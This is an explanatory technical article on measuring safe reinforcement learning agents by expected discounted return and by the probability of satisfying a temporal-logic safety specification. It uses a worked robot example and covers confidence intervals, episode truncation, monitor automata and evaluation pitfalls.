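# Measuring safe reinforcement learning: expected discounted return and the probability of satisfying a specification

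## What do the two metrics measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation and picks an action. The action changes the situation and earns a numerical reward, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a requirement that the behaviour must meet, such as "never collide with a person". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it as learning the best available behaviour while obeying a formal safety requirement, both during training and afterwards.

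Researchers judge a safe reinforcement learning agent on two numbers. The expected discounted return is the average reward the agent collects, with later rewards counting for less. The satisfaction probability is the chance that a run of the agent's behaviour meets the specification. Both are averages over the same random runs, but they can rank the same behaviours in opposite orders, as the example of a robot with three options shows.

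### A robot, an icy path and a discount factor

A robot stands at one side of a yard, and its goal is at the other. The short route takes 5 steps over ice, and the robot falls with probability 0.10. The long route takes 15 steps around the ice, and the robot falls with probability 0.005. The robot can also stay where it is. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no other reward. A run ends when the robot reaches the goal, when it falls, or after 20 steps.

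These numbers are fictional, but the dilemma is standard. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses a test task called Bridge Crossing, a 20-by-20 grid with lava between the start and the goal. Each move has a 4 percent chance of going in an unintended direction. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common learning algorithm that in its plain form optimizes only reward, immediately settled on the straight path up. In one version of the map, the safe path goes around the lava to the right.

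Both the yard and the lava grid are Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions for each state, a reward function, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The robot's states are its positions, plus one for having fallen.

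A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a general definition, in which a policy maps the whole path so far to a probability for each available action. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy always puts probability 1 on a single action. "Take the short route", "take the long route" and "stand still" are three deterministic policies.

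Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left to make. The probability that a run begins with a particular sequence of states and actions is then the product of the probabilities of each step. In an example from Goodall and colleagues, the environment moves the agent to a certain state with probability 0.7, the policy picks a certain action there with probability 0.4, and that action leads back to the same state with probability 0.5. The probability that a run begins this way is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14.

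One sampled run is called an episode, or rollout. *Core Concepts*, the introduction to MASA, an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. Termination happens when the task ends in success or failure, and truncation happens when time runs out. A robot's episode terminates if the robot arrives or falls, and is truncated at the 20-step limit if the robot stands still.

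Now write r_t for the reward at step t, with the starting state as step 0. The discounted return of an episode is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γ^t r_t

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much future rewards matter. The robot's γ is 0.95, at which a reward loses half its weight in 13 to 14 steps. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in a process that never ends: a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

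The expected discounted return, J(π), is the mean of this sum over all the episodes that the policy can produce, each weighted by its probability:

J(π) = E_π[ Σ γ^t r_t ]

On the short route, the robot arrives at step 5 with probability 0.90, when the reward has a weight of 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774. With probability 0.10 it falls and gets nothing, wherever on the ice the fall happens. So J(π) = 0.90 × 0.774 ≈ 0.696. This is an average over trips, each of which has a return of either 0.774 or 0. The long route has J(π) = 0.995 × 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.995 × 0.463 ≈ 0.461, and standing still has J(π) = 0.

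The convention for assigning rewards can change these returns. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues attach the reward to the state, as the calculation above does, so a goal reached at step 5 has weight γ⁵. Goodall and colleagues attach it to the state and action together. The robot takes the action that brings it to the goal at step 4, so the reward would have weight γ⁴, and the two routes would have returns of 0.733 and 0.485. The order of the policies stays the same, but two papers could report different returns for identical behaviour.

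### Statements about a single run

Expressing "never" requires a different method, which starts by labeling the states. A function assigns to each state the set of basic facts that hold there. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of whether a vehicle is in a safe zone and whether a traffic light is green. The robot needs only two labels, *fallen* and *goal*. Each run then has a sequence of label sets, one per step, and a specification, written φ, is a formal statement of which sequences are acceptable.

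The usual language for this is linear temporal logic (LTL). It combines the ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) with operators that refer to time:

- G a ("always"): a holds now and at every later step.
- F a ("eventually"): a holds now or at some later step.
- a U b ("until"): b holds at some step, and a holds at every step before it.
- X a ("next"): a holds at the next step.

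"Until" is the most basic operator that reaches beyond the next step. F a is shorthand for "true until a", and G a is shorthand for ¬F¬a, meaning that a is never false. Operators can also be nested, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' formula G(r ∨ X g), which requires at every step that r holds or that g holds one step later. The order of nesting matters because G F b requires b to hold again and again, without end, while F G b requires b to become true at some point and stay true. A run in which b switches on and off forever satisfies G F b but not F G b.

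LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, but the robot's episodes are finite. The simplest fix is to repeat the last state forever, so that a fallen robot stays down and a robot at the goal stays there.

For the robot, G ¬fallen means that it never falls, F goal means that it eventually reaches the goal, and ¬fallen U goal means that it reaches the goal without falling first. The choice of formula is easy to overlook but can determine the result. A robot that stands still always satisfies G ¬fallen but never satisfies ¬fallen U goal.

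G ¬fallen is a safety specification, which Alshiekh and colleagues describe as a requirement that "something bad should never happen". More exactly, every run that violates a safety specification has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. G ¬fallen meets this definition because nothing after a fall can undo the violation. Safety specifications can ban certain states, as in "the water level never drops below one litre", or constrain timing, as in "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". F goal is not a safety specification, because a robot that has not reached the goal might still do so. "Reach the goal within 20 steps" is one, because it can no longer be satisfied once 20 steps have passed without the robot reaching the goal.

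### From a verdict to a probability

An LTL formula φ is either true or false of a single run. A policy π in a random environment has many possible runs, and its satisfaction probability, Pr_π(ρ ⊨ φ), is the total probability of the runs ρ that satisfy φ (⊨ means "satisfies"). With φ = G ¬fallen, the satisfaction probability is 0.90 for the short route, 0.995 for the long route, and 1 for standing still.

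The satisfaction probability is the mean score over a policy's episodes, where an episode scores 1 if it satisfies φ and 0 if it does not. Like J(π), it is an expectation over those episodes, but it averages a different quantity. The return adds up the rewards in an episode, giving later rewards less weight, while the score depends only on whether the episode as a whole satisfies φ. If φ forbids falling, a fall at step 14 makes the score 0, just as a fall at step 1 does.

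Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express claims about such probabilities. Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, describes its main operator as one that sets a threshold on the probability of a set of runs. For instance, P≥0.99 [G ¬fallen] means that the robot stays upright with probability at least 0.99. This formula is true or false of the Markov chain that the policy produces, whereas an LTL formula is true or false of a single run. It is true of the long route and of standing still, and false of the short route. Policies with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.50 both fail, and the result doesn't show how far each is from the threshold. PCTL formulas can also include a time limit. For example, MASA supports formulas that require the probability of failure within T steps to be at most p.

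A satisfaction probability is a fact about a policy and its environment, whether or not anybody ever runs an episode. With the full table of transition probabilities, one can calculate it. The lecture slides for PRISM, a program that does such calculations, contain a small example in which a sender tries to deliver a message. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01, and otherwise leads to another attempt. The chance of success without any failure on the way is

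0.98 + 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.01² × 0.98 + … = 98/99 ≈ 0.990

and the calculation involves no sampling at all.

Researchers seldom have such a table for a learning agent, so they estimate the satisfaction probability by running episodes. The estimate, called the empirical satisfaction rate, is the fraction of sampled episodes that satisfied φ. It changes from one batch to the next. If the true probability is 0.90, fifty trips over the ice might include 43 safe ones, and the next fifty might include 47. Similarly, the average return of a batch of episodes estimates J(π) and varies between batches.

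### Two opposite rankings

These are the exact values for the robot:

| Policy | Steps to the goal | Probability of a fall | Expected discounted return J(π) | Probability of never falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 5 | 0.10 | 0.696 | 0.90 |
| Long route | 15 | 0.005 | 0.461 | 0.995 |
| Stand still | never arrives | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The short route has the highest expected discounted return, followed by the long route and then standing still, but the order is reversed for the probability of never falling.

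For the two routes, discounting causes the reversal. At γ = 1 the return would equal the probability of arriving, which is 0.90 for the short route and 0.995 for the long one, so the long route would win on both measures. The ranking by return switches at γ ≈ 0.990, where discounting over ten extra steps cancels the gain from the lower risk of a fall. Standing still, however, has the lowest return and the highest safety at any discount factor above 0, because the specification G ¬fallen does not require the robot to move.

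Expected return and the probability of satisfying a specification can rank policies differently even without discounting. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which the score reflects the margin by which a run satisfies the specification. A policy that usually satisfies it by a wide margin and otherwise violates it can have a higher expected score than one that always satisfies it narrowly.

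### The constrained problem

No policy in the table comes first in both columns, so somebody has to decide how the two numbers bear on each other. The usual answer in safe reinforcement learning is to maximise one and put a limit on the other. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state the problem as follows, for an MDP with some unsafe states, a discount factor γ and a threshold p:

maximise J(π) among all policies π with Pr_π(reach an unsafe state) ≤ p

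Goodall and colleagues write the limit as Pr_π(ρ ⊨ φ) ≥ 1 − ε, where φ is any safety specification in LTL. If φ is G ¬unsafe and ε equals p, the two versions are the same. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that the version with unsafe states can express any LTL safety specification if one adds to the state a small memory that tracks progress towards a violation. The specification then becomes a ban on certain enlarged states.

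Goodall and colleagues set p at 0.01 for Bridge Crossing. This threshold rules out the robot's short route, which has a fall probability of 0.10, and allows the long route, which has a higher return than standing still. If p were 0.10, the short route would be allowed and would have the highest return. If p were below 0.005, standing still would be the only one of the three policies allowed, with a return of 0. The strictest setting is p = 0, which they call hard or almost-sure safety.

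Policies may also randomise, which helps a little at p = 0.01. If the robot takes the short route with probability 1/19 and the long route otherwise, its fall probability is (0.10 + 18 × 0.005)/19 = 0.01, exactly the limit, and its return rises from 0.461 to about 0.473. No other mixture of the three policies has a higher return within the limit. Sending the robot over the ice now and then seems odd, but the constraint allows rare dangerous episodes because it limits only the probability of a fall across all episodes.

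The two metrics also treat time differently, since only the reward is discounted. At γ = 0.95, a goal reached at step 15 counts for 0.463, while a fall at step 15 counts in full. Harm is not discounted because, as Goodall and colleagues warn, a policy could then score well by pushing its violations far into the future, without ever meeting the requirement. With the same discount, a certain fall at step 100 would count for less than 0.006.

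Discounting the reward but not the constraint makes the problem harder to solve. A memoryless policy is always enough to maximise J(π) alone, but with the undiscounted constraint, an optimal memoryless policy may not exist. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore allow policies that depend on the history of the run. In the yard, the reward still to come at step 12 has 0.95¹², or 54 percent, of its weight at the start, while a fall is exactly as bad as it was at step 0. A shortcut over the ice that was worth the risk early on may no longer be worth it, even though the robot is standing in the same place.

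## How is expected discounted return estimated from episodes?

The short route's return of 0.696 came from known probabilities. Without them, researchers have to estimate J(π) from sampled episodes. *Gym-ANM* (2021), which presents simulated electricity networks for testing learning agents, describes the usual procedure:

1. Freeze the policy, so that no learning happens during the evaluation.
2. Draw a start state and run the policy for at most T steps. Do this n times, with fresh randomness each time.
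3. Compute the discounted return of each episode.
4. Average the n returns. The average, Ĵ, is the estimate of J(π).

Statisticians call this Monte Carlo estimation. The returns produced during training come from a policy that keeps changing, but the first step is easy to skip because those returns are already available.

Suppose the robot makes 100 trips over the ice and arrives 88 times. Then Ĵ = 0.88 × 0.774 ≈ 0.681, a little below the true value of 0.696.

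### Error bars

The likely error of such an estimate depends on the spread of the returns and the number of episodes, n. On the short route, where a return is either 0.774 or 0, the standard deviation of the returns is 0.774 × √(0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 0.232. Dividing this by √n gives the standard deviation of the average, called the standard error. For 100 episodes it is 0.232/10 ≈ 0.023, and halving it takes 400 episodes.

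An evaluator who doesn't know the true standard deviation uses the sample standard deviation, s. The usual 95 percent interval is Ĵ ± 1.96 s/√n, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve. For the batch with 88 arrivals, s is about 0.253 and the interval runs from 0.631 to 0.730.

The bootstrap computes a confidence interval by resampling the observed returns instead of using a bell curve. A program draws n returns at random from the n observed ones, allowing repeats, and records their average. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the range covered by the middle 95 percent of the averages is the interval.

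Both methods can fail badly when the important event is rare. On the long route, the probability that 100 trips include no fall is 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. Every return in such a batch is 0.463, so s is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, which misses the true value of 0.461. The bootstrap gives the same interval because it resamples identical numbers. The error is small here because a fall reduces the return by only 0.463, but it would be much larger if a fall carried a penalty of −100.

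Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, in *PyDSMC*, present a tool that computes such intervals for any agent with a standard software interface. They call a method sound if its 95 percent intervals contain the true value at least 95 percent of the time, whatever the distribution. Bell-curve intervals are not sound. Sound methods exist for returns with known limits a and b, and the simplest uses Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

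|Ĵ − J(π)| ≤ (b − a) √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Crossing the yard takes at least 5 steps, so the robot's return lies between 0 and 0.774. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is ±0.105, about twice the half-width of the bell-curve interval.

The width of the bound depends on the limits assumed for the return. If we know only that each reward lies between 0 and 1, the return at γ = 0.95 could be anything from 0 to 20, and the bound grows to ±2.7. The number of episodes needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the range, so an error of at most 0.02 takes about 2,800 episodes with the tight limits and over 1.8 million with limits of 0 and 20.

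A second sound method, named DKW after Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, makes more use of the data. It bounds how far the sampled distribution of returns can be from the true one, then computes the mean for the worst and best distributions within that bound. For 100 episodes, the lower end of the interval is the mean after moving 13.6 percent of the returns to the lowest possible value, and the upper end is the mean after moving the same share to the highest. If all 100 trips on the long route succeed, DKW gives an interval from 0.400 to 0.505, while Hoeffding gives 0.358 to 0.568. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) proves that the DKW interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval and is half as wide when all the samples are equal.

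Even so, the interval can be wide after many episodes if the return is only known to lie in a wide range. After 10,000 episodes of the Atari game Breakout, Gros and colleagues measured an average discounted return of 1.55, with a DKW interval from 1.52 to 13.28. The upper end is high because the interval allows for 1.4 percent of episodes reaching a score of 864, the maximum for the undiscounted game. A tighter limit on the discounted score would narrow the interval.

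### Episodes that stop too early

None of these intervals accounts for rewards after step T. If no reward exceeds R_max in size, the missing part of the return is at most

γ^T R_max + γ^(T+1) R_max + … = γ^T R_max (1 + γ + γ² + …) = γ^T R_max / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, T = 500 and R_max = 1, the bound is 0.00657/0.01 ≈ 0.66. The full return could be as large as 100, so an error of 0.66 may be acceptable. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would require episodes of 917 steps.

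In *Simulating Discounted Costs*, Fox and Glynn (1989) point out that running more episodes doesn't remove this error, because with a fixed cut-off the average converges to the wrong value. Longer episodes reduce the bias, but an evaluator with a fixed amount of computing time can run fewer of them. Fox and Glynn show that the best cut-off grows with the logarithm of the available computing time.

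Poiani, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning*, propose mixing episodes of different lengths. Early rewards have the most weight, so it makes sense to sample early steps more often than late ones. The estimator divides each reward at step t by the number of episodes that reached step t, which keeps the estimate of the T-step return unbiased as long as at least one episode runs for all T steps. Their mix of lengths minimises, up to a constant factor, the width of a Hoeffding-type confidence interval valid in any environment. It would work poorly in the yard, though, where the only reward comes on arrival, so a trip cut off at step 3 gives no information about the return.

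The yard example also shows why an episode's log must record how the episode ended. If the time limit were 10 steps instead of 20, every robot on the long route would still be walking when time ran out, with a total reward of 0, the same as a robot that had fallen. The estimate for the long route would be 0 instead of 0.461.

*Gymnasium* (2024) describes the most common interface between agents and environments, which signals termination and truncation separately because no rewards follow termination, while truncation leaves the tail of the discounted sum missing. An evaluator can leave the tail out and state a bound on the resulting error, or estimate it with a learned value function, which many algorithms already train to predict future return. The tail has a weight of γ^T, so with γ = 0.99 and truncation at T = 500, an error of 10 in that prediction shifts the estimate by only 0.066. Truncation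 also complicates the verdict on a specification, which needs separate treatment.

The distinction between time-outs and real endings also affects training. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a grid world with two goals in which an agent that treated time-outs as real endings failed to learn the policy that is best without a time limit. In the paper's tests on two simulated walking robots, evaluation episodes could last up to a million steps. At γ = 0.99, the discounted reward left out after that many steps is negligible.

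### Discounting as a random stopping time

Random stopping gives an estimate of an infinite discounted sum from finite episodes without truncation bias. Each episode stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, and the estimate is the sum of its rewards without discounting. The reward at step t counts only if the episode continues through t chances to stop, which happens with probability γ^t. The expected total is therefore Σ γ^t E[r_t], which is J(π).

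In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025) trace this equivalence to a 1970 book and stress that it holds only in expectation. *Parameter Critic* (2020) gives the procedure in code form: draw a random length from a geometric distribution, run the policy for that many steps, and sum the raw rewards.

Random stopping makes the returns noisier. Consider a process that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.99. Its discounted return is exactly 100 in every episode. With random stopping, the average is still 100, but the standard deviation is 99.5. On the robot's short route, random stopping makes each return 1 with probability 0.696 and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation roughly doubles, from 0.232 to 0.460, so it takes nearly 400 episodes to match the precision of 100 ordinary ones. Random stopping also has almost no benefit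 here, because these trips last at most 5 steps anyway.

Random stopping can be worthwhile for long-running processes because the average episode at γ = 0.99 collects only 100 rewards, while fixed truncation needs 917 steps to reach an error of 0.01. Fox and Glynn found that random stopping works better than fixed truncation when the computing budget is large, but truncation may be better when the budget is modest and discounting is steep. *Optimal unbiased estimation for expected cumulative discounted cost*, by Cui, Fu and colleagues, derives the best distributions for the random length, which need not be geometric.

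J(π) can also be read as the probability that the robot reaches the goal before a random stop, with a 5 percent chance of stopping at every step. That chance follows from the choice of γ and may not correspond to anything real about the yard.

### Discounted training, undiscounted scores

Researchers often choose γ to help the algorithm learn rather than to suit the task. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) observes that γ plays a central role in most algorithms, yet researchers usually report the average undiscounted sum of rewards per episode. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) illustrates the mismatch. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 1,000 steps ahead adds about 0.00004 to the discounted return, and some of the paper's tasks last twice that long. Training without a discount would avoid this mismatch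 but tends to be unstable.

Discounted and undiscounted returns can rank policies in opposite orders, as they do for the robot's two routes. The disagreement can be much larger in tasks that give a reward at every step. For example, suppose two walking robots are evaluated for up to 1,000 steps. The first receives 5 per step but always falls at step 500, which ends the episode. The second receives 4.9 per step and never falls. At γ = 0.99, their discounted returns are about 497 and 490, so the robot that always falls scores slightly higher. Their undiscounted returns are 2,500 and 4,900.

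Gros and colleagues measured a similar effect in an agent on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot whose episode ends if its torso leaves a permitted range of heights. The discounted return at γ = 0.99 had a mean of 486 and a standard deviation of 10, or 2 percent of the mean. The undiscounted return had a mean of 4,782 and a standard deviation of 886, or 19 percent. Some episodes ended much earlier than others, but a fall after several hundred steps barely changes the discounted return, so this measure can miss safety failures that happen late in an episode.

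If an episode has no natural end, its undiscounted score grows with the time limit T, so T is part of the metric's definition.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sensibly recommends measuring performance by the discounted return if the discount is part of the problem, and by the undiscounted return if the discount was added only to make the algorithm work. Researchers can easily compute both from the same episodes.

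The timing of rewards can also determine which policy ranks higher. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that get a single reward at the end of an episode if they have met their objective. Discounting favours early success when episodes can end early, but when all episodes have the same length, it scales every policy's score by the same factor and does not change the ranking. If the robot had to wait until step 20 for its reward, the short route would have a return of 0.323 and the long route 0.357, so the safer, long route would rank higher even at γ = 0.95.

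### Sampled or greedy actions

When a learned policy chooses its actions at random, a program testing it can either sample from the action probabilities, as in training, or always take the most probable action, which is called greedy evaluation. These are different policies, and their returns can be very different.

The randomised policy in the yard example crosses the ice once in 19 trips on average. Its greedy version never crosses the ice, which lowers the return from 0.473 to 0.461 and the fall probability from 0.01 to 0.005. If a policy crosses the ice 51 percent of the time, its greedy version crosses on every trip, and the fall probability rises from 0.053 to 0.10.

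Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents with PPO on eight games from ProcGen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. He then evaluated the same trained networks with sampled actions and with greedy actions on levels they had not seen. In Miner, sampled actions earned an average of 5.93 and greedy actions 0.60. Uniformly random actions earned 1.17, so greedy evaluation made a competent agent look worse than chance. In Fruitbot, greedy actions scored higher, with 25.79 against 22.89 for sampled ones, so no single correction factor can convert one kind of score into the other.

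A plausible explanation for Miner is that a greedy agent can repeat the same failing move forever, while an agent that samples its actions would eventually get past the obstacle. Keshari did not isolate that mechanism. His training runs were also short by the standards of the field, which leaves policies more random than longer training might. Greedy and sampled actions would differ little for a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one action. Still, his audit of published code suggests that few researchers choose between the two deliberately. Of eleven ProcGen codebases that test on unseen levels, all sample their policy-gradient agents' actions, and nine do so without setting this explicitly at evaluation.

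A safety evaluation should choose actions by the same rule that the deployed agent will follow. Published results should include that rule, γ, the time limit, the treatment of truncated episodes, the number of episodes and the type of interval. They should also describe the start states, since a robot that begins half its episodes on the far side of the ice will score higher with the same policy.

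### Why a learned value function is no substitute

Many algorithms already include a value function, also called the critic, which predicts the return from any state. Averaging its predictions over the start states gives a prediction of J(π) without any new episodes, so it looks like a quicker alternative to running them.

A critic learns partly from its own earlier predictions, so it can fit its training targets closely and still be wrong about the returns the agent gets. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports a case of this in training a model on mathematics problems. The critic's predictions soon explained almost all the variance in its training targets, but those targets contained its older estimates, so the close fit was not evidence of accuracy.

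A critic's errors are often overestimates. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) compares critic predictions with average returns over 25 episodes on simulated robots, and finds that the critic of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control, overestimates in most of the environments. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) finds the same tendency on physical robots. On all five tasks, the baseline method's critic overrated stretches of poor behaviour, by 0.019 to 0.114 on average. That comparison covers only successful episodes in which a human had stepped in, so it is weak evidence for the size of the error in other episodes.

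A critic can also give similar values to states within one episode even though their expected returns differ, which *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls "value flattening". To detect it, the researchers sampled many continuations from a fixed state and averaged the results, which is the Monte Carlo procedure with a different starting point. In the yard example, a flattened critic might give nearly the same value to a robot on the ice and a robot safely past it.

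A critic's prediction also has no error bar, so the prediction alone doesn't show whether it is off by 1 percent or 50 percent. The error in an average of fresh episodes, by contrast, shrinks predictably as n grows.

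## How is the probability of satisfying a specification estimated from episodes?

The episodes that give an average return can also give an estimate of the satisfaction probability. The evaluator runs the frozen policy as before and then takes four steps:

1. Label every state of the episode, including the first and the last, with the basic facts that hold there.
2. Feed the sequence of label sets to a monitor, a program that tracks the specification and gives a verdict.
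3. Record 1 if the episode satisfied the specification and 0 if it didn't.
4. Average these scores over all episodes.

The empirical satisfaction rate is the fraction of episodes that satisfy the specification. If 88 of 100 trips over the ice end without a fall, the rate for G ¬fallen is 0.88. Running more episodes tends to bring the rate closer to the true probability, but some errors remain however many episodes the evaluator runs.

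Mislabeled episodes bias the estimate. If a tilt sensor misses one fall in ten, the short route appears to have a satisfaction probability of 0.91 instead of 0.90. Running more episodes makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

### A monitor for the robot

Suppose the robot must reach the goal and never fall, which is written in LTL as G ¬fallen ∧ F goal. Goodall and colleagues use a formula of the same form for a small Pacman game, where the player must avoid a ghost and eventually collect food.

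The monitor can be a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them as it reads each label set. Three states are enough here:

| Current state | Next state if no label holds | Next state if *goal* holds | Next state if *fallen* holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (start) | Walking | Arrived | Failed |
| Arrived | Arrived | Arrived | Failed |
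| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

On a successful short trip, the label sets at steps 0 to 4 are empty, and the set at step 5 is {goal}. The monitor stays in Walking through step 4 and moves to Arrived at step 5, where the episode terminates and scores 1. If the robot falls at step 3, the sets at steps 0 to 2 are empty, and the set at step 3 is {fallen}. The monitor then moves to Failed, which it can never leave, and the episode scores 0.

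The label of an episode's final state matters because a fall ends the episode. A program that labels only the state before each action misses every fall, so it would report a perfect satisfaction rate for G ¬fallen.

Even a simple safety rule can need a monitor with memory. Goodall and colleagues give the example G(a → X b), which means that whenever a holds, b must hold at the next step. The first state has the labels {a, b}. The next state has the label {b} with probability 0.7, which meets this requirement, and the label {a} with probability 0.3, which violates it. The label {a} is a violation only because a held one step earlier, so the monitor needs a state that records that b must hold now.

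In their safety monitors, an automaton's "accepting" state means that the monitor has detected a violation, which is the opposite of what many people would expect. Someone reading monitor code who takes acceptance for success would report a satisfaction rate of 0.88 as 0.12.

MASA has a ready-made monitor for specifications that combine a target with something to avoid. For each episode it reports separately whether the agent reached the target, whether it violated the avoid condition, and whether it satisfied the specification. All three values are worth keeping because a robot that falls has a different problem from one that runs out of time.

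Monitors can also report numbers that could be mistaken for satisfaction rates. *Constraints Tour*, a MASA tutorial, runs several monitors on one four-action episode that reaches an unsafe state. One of them reports an "unsafe fraction" above its limit of 0.1. That fraction comes from a single episode, so it can't be the fraction of episodes that violated the specification.

### What a finite episode can settle

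LTL formulas describe infinite runs, and every sampled episode stops. Whether this matters depends on the specification. Take a second robot that patrols the yard without end and has to return to its charger again and again, which is G F charger. The table shows what a finite episode can prove about five specifications:

| Specification | Can an episode confirm it? | Can an episode refute it? |
|---|---|---|
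| G ¬fallen (never fall) | No | Yes, by a fall |
| F goal (eventually arrive) | Yes, by arriving | No |
| G F charger (return to the charger infinitely often) | No | No |
| ¬fallen U goal (arrive without falling first) | Yes, by arriving upright | Yes, by a fall before arrival |
| No fall in the first 20 steps | Yes, after 20 steps | Yes, by a fall |

A robot that has stayed upright for a million steps could still fall at the next one, and one that has wandered for a million steps could still reach its destination. Similarly, a patrolling robot's past visits to its charger, whether there were 500 or none, don't determine whether it will visit in the future.

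Goodall and colleagues note that a formula is a safety specification if it uses only "and", "or", X and G, with "not" applied only to single labels. Each such formula has a finite automaton that detects any violation after finitely many steps. "Infinitely often" instead needs a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely many times, and no finite episode can show that a run does this.

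The "no" entries apply when the process would have continued after the episode stopped, as it does after truncation. If the episode terminates, no later step can change whether the specification is satisfied. For example, a robot that reaches the goal without falling stays there, so its episode confirms G ¬fallen.

### Counting inconclusive episodes

A monitor that respects these limits returns "satisfied" if every continuation of the labels would satisfy the specification, "violated" if no continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The robot that stands still for 20 steps gets an inconclusive verdict on G ¬fallen. It would never fall, but the labels alone don't show this.

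An evaluator then has to decide what to do with the inconclusive episodes. Suppose the time limit is 10 steps and 1,000 robots set out on the long route, which takes 15. Say that 3 of them fall within the limit and 997 are still walking when time runs out. For ¬fallen U goal, the true satisfaction probability is 0.995, and the possible treatments give very different results:

- If inconclusive episodes count as satisfied, the rate is 0.997.
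- If they count as violations, the rate is 0.
- If the evaluator drops them, the rate is 0 out of 3, which is also 0.

Dropping inconclusive episodes is the worst choice. No finite episode can refute F goal, so the conclusive episodes are all successes and the estimated rate is always 1, even for a robot that reaches the goal once in a thousand tries. In a process that never terminates, no finite episode can confirm G ¬fallen, so the conclusive episodes are all failures and the rate is always 0.

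A safer report gives both extremes, here 0 and 0.997, and the share of inconclusive episodes, 99.7 percent. This range is too wide to be a useful estimate of the satisfaction probability, but it shows that the time limit is too short. With a limit of 20 steps, every robot on the long route has arrived or fallen, so the two extremes are equal.

If a process has no natural end, raising the step limit never eliminates the gap between the lower and upper estimates of the probability, because an episode without a fall could still have one later. The evaluator can instead change the specification to "no fall in the first T steps", which can be checked by running each episode for T steps. It is then correct to count episodes without a fall as successes, as long as the published claim includes T.

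An evaluator who stops some episodes early can still estimate the probability of survival by multiplying the estimates for successive intervals. Suppose that 10 of 200 episodes fail before step 500. Of the 190 that survive, the evaluator stops 95 at step 500 for lack of time and lets the other 95 continue, and 5 of these fail before step 1,000. The estimated probability of surviving the first 500 steps is 190/200 = 0.95, and the estimated probability of then surviving the next 500 is 90/95 ≈ 0.947. Their product, 0.90, is the estimate for 1,000 steps. The fraction of episodes with no observed failure, 185/200 = 0.925, is not a valid estimate because it mixes two time limits. Statisticians also multiply interval estimates when patients leave a medical trial early. The method works only if the decision to stop an episode does not depend on how much danger the agent is in.

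### A small hazard over a long run

The time limit can change a satisfaction probability completely. Suppose the patrolling robot falls with probability 0.0001 at every step, whatever has happened before. The probability that it's still upright after T steps is (1 − 0.0001)^T:

| Steps | Probability of no fall |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.905 |
| 10,000 | 0.368 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 |
| Infinite run | 0 |

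An evaluator who runs episodes of 1,000 steps will estimate the satisfaction probability at about 0.905. Running a million such episodes will make that estimate very precise, but the true satisfaction probability of G ¬fallen, which has no time limit, is 0.

At ten steps per second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes and 10,000 take about 17 minutes. So a robot that passes nine out of ten 1,000-step tests would probably fall within its first 17 minutes of work. To stay upright for 10,000 steps with probability 0.99, it would need a hazard of about one in a million per step.

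Truncating episodes at step T distorts the estimate of discounted return much less than the estimate of satisfaction probability, because the total discounted reward after step T shrinks quickly as T grows. The satisfaction probability has no discount, so every failure could occur after step T, and no T chosen in advance is long enough for every system.

The time limit can also determine which policy looks safer. Suppose a second robot falls during its first few steps with probability 0.20 and is perfectly safe afterwards. After 1,000 steps, the patrolling robot has the higher probability of satisfying the specification, 0.905 against 0.80. The order reverses at about 2,230 steps, and after 10,000 steps the patrolling robot's probability is 0.368, while the second robot's is still 0.80.

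Plotting the fraction of surviving episodes against time helps show whether the danger is over. A curve that drops early and then stays level suggests that it is, as for a robot that has crossed the ice. But a small hazard can remain even when the curve looks level, because a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step lowers the curve by only about 0.001 over 1,000 steps.

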